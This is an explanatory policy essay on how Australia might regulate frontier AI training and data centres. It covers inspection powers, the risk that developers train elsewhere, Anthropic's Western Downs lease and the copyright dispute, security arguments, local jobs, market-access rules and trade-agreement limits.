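An inspector looking for an undeclared training run might enter a hall where a hospital is training a model on patients' scans. Copying every drive would expose those patients' data in an investigation of another company. Handing over the data could also put the compute provider in breach of the GDPR, under which a processor may handle data only as its customer instructs, unless EU or national law requires otherwise.

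A German or EU statute could authorise an inspection in Frankfurt, but a demand from an Australian regulator alone could not. Australia would have to get the records from the developer or ask European authorities for help. For sites in Australia, Parliament should give inspectors express authority in the AI standards, so that providers can admit them without breaching their privacy duties.

Inspectors' authority could increase in stages. They would start with the records used for workload monitoring, such as chip-hours, billing records and power readings, which contain little or no personal data. If those suggested an undeclared training run, inspectors could examine one customer's job records. They would need approval from a judge or another independent official to open datasets or logs. They would do this on the developer's own computers and take away only their findings, not copies of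 the data.

These limits would slow inspections, and a dishonest developer could use the time to delete evidence. At the first stage, before anyone had permission to read the records, the regulator would need the power to order the developer and the compute provider to preserve them. Inspectors could also miss a run hidden under another customer's account, unless they found a reason in the billing records to look there.

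## Would developers simply train somewhere else?

The main objection to facility-level rules is that developers can choose where to train. An Australian inspector can enter a data centre in Queensland but not one in Virginia. If Australia's rules are strict, a developer can train its model in Virginia and sell it in Sydney, so Australia loses the investment and gets the same model anyway.

The objection that developers would train elsewhere makes four assumptions: that another site would be nearly as good for training, that the rules are expensive compared with a site's other costs, that Australia cannot regulate a model trained abroad, and that Australia has an investment to lose. Australia hosts no known frontier training, so the last assumption depends on what developers have offered to build there and what agreements they have signed.

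### Plans and contracts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Treasurer Jim Chalmers in April 2026 to discuss entering the Australian market and building data centres, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). A Treasury briefing note tied the company's proposed US$15 billion investment in AI infrastructure to greater certainty about copyright, as The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* reports. The wording quoted by Gilbert + Tobin is narrower, making only "investment in model development" depend on copyright. The difference matters because a company can build a data centre without training models in it.

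Anthropic promised in its April memorandum with the government to align any future Australian operations with the March expectations, according to *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026). W.Media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* notes that the memorandum is non-binding and commits neither side to an investment. The public announcements did not mention copyright, although it had come up in Anthropic's talks with Australian data-centre companies.

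Anthropic's plans became more specific in July. *Anthropic plans to buy 1.4-GW Australian data centre capacity, AFR reports* (2026) describes confidential tender documents for a project of at least 1.4 GW, costing up to US$15 billion, with 1 GW in use by the end of 2027. To train models there, Anthropic would need copyright changes that the government had ruled out, according to Capital Brief's *‘Turning point’*. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI companies offered tens of billions of dollars in data-centre investment in exchange for the right to train on Australian works, and that the offer split the Labor Party.

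Albanese rejected the copyright exemption again on 15 July, and Anthropic still signed the Western Downs lease two months later. But unnamed people familiar with the plans said the site was for inference rather than training, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic заключила первое соглашение об аренде ИИ ЦОД в Австралии* (2026), a Russian article based on a Reuters report. The company could later decide to train there, since the same chips can usually do both.

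OpenAI agreed in 2025 to use a data centre in Sydney, but it has since said it isn't ready to discuss local training until copyright is settled. *Global AI leaders bet on Australia’s success*, from the government's trade and investment agency, Austrade, reports that Microsoft plans to spend A$25 billion in Australia through 2029, partly on AI supercomputing, and that Amazon is expanding too. Neither announcement is evidence of frontier training in Australia.

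So far, copyright law seems to have kept out training but not data centres. Nobody can say how much more developers would have built under a different law. Anthropic once discussed up to 5 GW of capacity in New South Wales alone. It reportedly wanted permission to train in Australia before its stock exchange listing. It listed on 19 November without that permission, but it still has the lease.

This creates a problem for the AI standards. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) summarises the September proposals, which cover data centres of 30 MW or more and set separate safety conditions for frontier training. If Anthropic uses Western Downs only for inference, one of the country's biggest data centres will have to meet the data centre rules but not the training conditions. Anthropic could avoid those conditions without leaving Australia by training its models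 in the United States and answering customers' requests from Queensland.

### Moving a training run

Training data is easy to move, since a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry a 60-terabyte dataset in 80 minutes. Companies also switch sites. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Elon Musk as saying that his company leased Colossus 1, a huge data centre, to Anthropic because it had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. But both sites are in the Memphis area, so the move shows that a developer can change buildings and is weaker evidence that it can easily change countries.

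Moving a training run is difficult because it requires another site with enough free chips and power. A frontier developer is unlikely to have 100 MW of chips idle for 40 days, so moving a run usually means delaying other work. The largest developers have the most choice of sites. According to a September headline on ServerNews, Anthropic had contracted for 14.8 GW of capacity over 11 months, about ten times the planned computing load at Western Downs. A smaller company with one site would have much less choice.

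The building itself is much harder to leave. In Kentucky, Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease for 401 MW of computing, worth about US$19 billion to the landlord, according to W.Media's *Anthropic signs 20-year lease for AI data center campus developed by TeraWulf* (2026). A company with that commitment will probably put up with a new water rule, but it could avoid a new rule on training by using the chips for other work.

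### What matters when choosing a site

W.Media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* reports that Anthropic's tender asked possible partners about their finances, land, development experience, energy supply, security credentials and ability to build on a very large scale. Olivia Shen, director of strategic technologies at USSC, a Sydney research centre that studies the United States, attributed Anthropic's interest in Australia to the country's land, renewable energy and stable democracy. She also said that uncertain regulation and local opposition in the United States gave Anthropic reason to spread its computing across countries.

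Most of the money goes on chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates that one site with 1,037 MW of computing has cost US$39.3 billion. At that rate, 1.4 GW would cost about US$53 billion. The tender's figure of US$15 billion is lower, probably because it leaves out the chips. If building rules added 10% to the US$15 billion, the US$53 billion total would rise by less than 3%. Developers also seem willing to accept some of the likely rules. ServerNews reports that Zerra plans to buy renewable power for Western Downs and pay for the grid connection itself.

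At the Kentucky price, the rent for Western Downs would be about US$3.4 billion a year. Paying A$100 million a year into a creators' fund would add only 2% to that.

Delay can cost far more. *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the state told the local council to pause its decision on Western Downs for 60 business days, or 12 weeks. The state is also preparing to take over approvals from councils and make developers show that they have community support. At US$2 per chip-hour, 12 weeks of computing in one of the four planned halls is worth about US$1 billion, or 14 years of payments into the A$100 million fund. Anthropic would not lose all of that, because it could use the chips elsewhere if it had the space, but the comparison shows why developers care about fast approvals.

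Austrade's *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment* promises investors that the AI standards will bring clearer rules and faster approvals, which the government can offer in return for conditions. Developers could well prefer predictable duties to lighter ones that might change halfway through construction. But the federal government can't deliver faster approvals alone, as the Queensland pause shows.

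Copyright differs from the other requirements because developers can't simply pay to comply when many of the owners are impossible to find. There is some evidence from Britain that this drives training elsewhere. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and AI Impact Assessment* (2026) calls copyright law "a significant constraint on competitive general-purpose model training", and large developers told the British government that they train elsewhere. But the department put no monetary value on the effect and stressed that its assessment was uncertain. Britain also has expensive electricity and long waits for grid connections, so copyright may be only one of several reasons developers train elsewhere.

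Permissive copyright law is not enough to attract training either. Japan and Singapore have some of the world's clearest permissions for training on copyrighted work, yet large developers usually train in the United States, where courts are still deciding whether this is lawful. A country can also have a large AI industry while frontier developers train their models elsewhere, as in Britain, which has nearly 6,000 AI companies with about 86,000 employees.

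### The government's case for hosting training

The Australian government wants AI training as well as data centres. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* gives that office two jobs: to design the AI standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia". These jobs can conflict, because the officials who write the conditions will also look unsuccessful if no developers train there.

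Abigail Bradshaw, who runs the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyberintelligence agency, argued on security grounds at a parliamentary hearing in September for hosting models in Australia. Information Age reports that her agency already has access to the most advanced models, but that this access is "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI and information officer, worried that a foreign supplier "can have a bad day and turn it off".

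These are good arguments for running models (inference) in Australia, but not for training them there. A developer could train a model in Virginia and copy the weights to Brisbane. A company that trained a model in Queensland could still refuse to let Defence use it, and would normally hold the encryption keys. Defence needs a contract that gives it a working copy on computers it controls, so that nobody else can switch the model off.

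Bradshaw also said ASD was learning about misbehaving agents "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", and suggested that the government could require early access to new models. Australia wouldn't need to host training for this either. Anthropic says that safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan already get early access and technical information, and Britain gets it even though most large developers train elsewhere. Those arrangements are voluntary, but a law could require the same access from any developer operating in Australia.

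It is harder to settle whether training would attract and keep Australian experts. Bradshaw thought it would, and Helen Wilson, an industry department official, said it would bring "our best and brightest home", citing Australians who had returned from Silicon Valley to work at the AI Safety Institute. But they came back before Australia had any frontier training, so the example shows that interesting jobs, rather than nearby chips, attracted them. Engineers can also run a training job in Queensland from California. To get this benefit, the government would need commitments from developers to put research teams in Australia as well as computers.

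Cameron Gifford, from the Prime Minister's department, hoped for "access and influence" with companies that train locally, including easier discussions between them and law enforcement. This is plausible, but the companies would also gain influence over the government, which may be reluctant to fine a developer or stop its training run after spending years attracting it.

Jenna Priestley, an official at the Attorney-General's Department, said that local training would give Australia more control over how developers pay rights holders, who currently get very little. She is right that Australian copyright law barely covers training overseas. But developers want the law changed before they come. If Parliament removed creators' right to refuse in order to attract training, creators would lose control over whether their work is used in exchange for more Australian control over how they are paid.

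### Jobs and local benefits

Data centres provide few permanent jobs for the money spent on them. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that US$50 billion of American data centres would create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs (O'Brien, 2025, *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers will create about 800*). At the same ratio, the A$32 billion Western Downs project would create about 360 permanent jobs and 1,100 construction jobs. This is a rough guide, because the two investment totals may include different equipment.

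A data centre would need roughly the same electricians, guards and technicians whether it did training or inference. Local jobs are therefore a reason to want one, if they outweigh the drawbacks, but not a reason to relax the conditions on training.

Many people near Western Downs don't want the data centre. Daily Maverick's *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026) reports that, of nearly 600 public submissions, two supported the project, one was neutral and 595 opposed it or asked for a delay. In its filing, the developer accepted that many of the submissions raised reasonable points about water, power, noise, roads and housing. People who object are more likely to write in than people who don't mind, so the figures don't measure opinion in the whole district. But opposition has already stopped other projects. Constantin notes that the property company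 Goodman abandoned an A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney in September.

These objections make the threat of relocation less worrying. If a site offers a few hundred jobs and strains the local water supply, residents may lose little if it goes elsewhere. Senator Pocock makes a similar point about the leverage that hosting supposedly provides. The national benefits would have to come from access to the models, research jobs, tax or shared computing, which a company must provide only if the law or a contract requires it.

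### Rules for anyone doing business in Australia

Australia could regulate developers that offer models there, wherever they train them, so strict rules on local training are not its only option. The EU's AI Act takes this approach with developers that place models on the EU market. The six duties Albanese announced in November would similarly bind frontier companies "when operating in Australia", in the words of The Straits Times. The law firm Clayton Utz had already read his July speech as a sign that access to the Australian market would come with conditions (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *From Principles to Power Points*).

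These rules defeat much of the relocation argument. OpenAI would gain nothing by moving a training run from Sydney to Texas if it had to report the same incidents in either case. Only some requirements depend on having a building in Australia:

| Requirement | Does it need a site in Australia? | If the developer trains abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Power, water and noise limits | Yes | Another country has the site and its costs |
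| Guards, staff vetting and network controls | Yes, wherever there is a copy of the weights | Australia can still protect copies used for local inference |
| Inspection of chips and power use | Yes | Australia needs the other country's help |
| Cutting off the power | Yes | Australia can only order the developer to stop |
| Reserved computing for local researchers | No, but a local site makes it easier to enforce | The developer could offer remote access |
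| Published safety framework | No | The duty still applies |
| Independent evaluation | No | The evaluator can work abroad or through secure remote access |
| Incident reporting | No | The duty still applies |
| Summary of training data | No | The duty can still apply, as in the EU |

Australia should apply its physical security rules to any data centre that holds a frontier model's weights, because weights stolen from an inference site are as useful to a thief as weights stolen from a training site. The rules would then cover Western Downs even if nobody ever trains a model there. Conditions on local computing and skills could depend on the size of the site, so that a company couldn't avoid them by doing only inference.

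Developers can also avoid market rules by refusing to sell in that market. One British proposal would have required imported models to be developed in compliance with UK copyright law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned that some developers might delay releasing their leading models in Britain, or withdraw, if licensing cost too much relative to the value of the British market. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

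Australia has about 28 million people and the EU about 450 million, so companies would give up less by leaving Australia. But few would leave over a requirement to publish a framework they had already written for California. They would be more likely to leave if they had to retrain a model without unlicensed Australian works. Market rules therefore work best for duties whose cost a developer can spread over many countries, and worst for changing what goes into the training data.

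They also take time to affect the data. The law firm MinterEllison notes that developers have already trained the current models on Australian works, so the planned framework is likely to affect future training runs most. Since developers regularly retrain and update their models, the wait may not be long.

Some developers would escape both kinds of rule. A company with no Australian office or customers could train abroad and publish its weights for anyone to download. Australia could regulate the businesses that use the model, but it would have little power over the developer. Parliament also has to define "operating in Australia". If the definition required a local office, a company could sell to Australians through a website and avoid the duties. But if it covered every website that Australians can open, the regulator would be responsible for companies it could not realistically supervise.

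### Trade agreements and American objections

Australia's free trade agreement with the United States limits both approaches. It generally stops either country from requiring the other's investors to buy local goods or transfer technology to local companies. But it lets a government offer an advantage on condition that an investor trains workers, builds facilities or does research in the country. The AI standards would therefore be less likely to breach the agreement if they offered faster approvals in exchange for research jobs than if they ordered every American developer to use Australian suppliers.

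The agreement also generally stops Australia from making an American company open a local office before it can sell services to Australians. A law that required OpenAI to train in Queensland or stop selling ChatGPT in Australia would be even harder to defend. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that includes Australia but not the United States, goes further. It generally bans governments from requiring companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business, with an exception for legitimate public policy.

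Rules that treat all companies equally are easier to defend, but they may still seem to target American companies. Bradshaw described OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as "several leagues ahead" of their competitors', so a capability threshold could at first apply mainly to these two American companies. Australia can reduce this risk by publishing the threshold and applying it to every developer that reaches it, including Australian ones.

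Australia could lose more from a political dispute with the United States than from a trade panel's ruling, because it depends on American chips. In February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that he considered unfair to American technology companies. In August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips. American businesses disagree about Australian copyright law, however. AI developers want Australia to relax it, while publishers say the plans for doing so would breach the trade agreement.

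The agreement lets each country take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security. Australia could use this exception to defend rules on stolen weights or on agents that break into government systems, but a fund that paid only Australian songwriters would be much harder to defend on security grounds.
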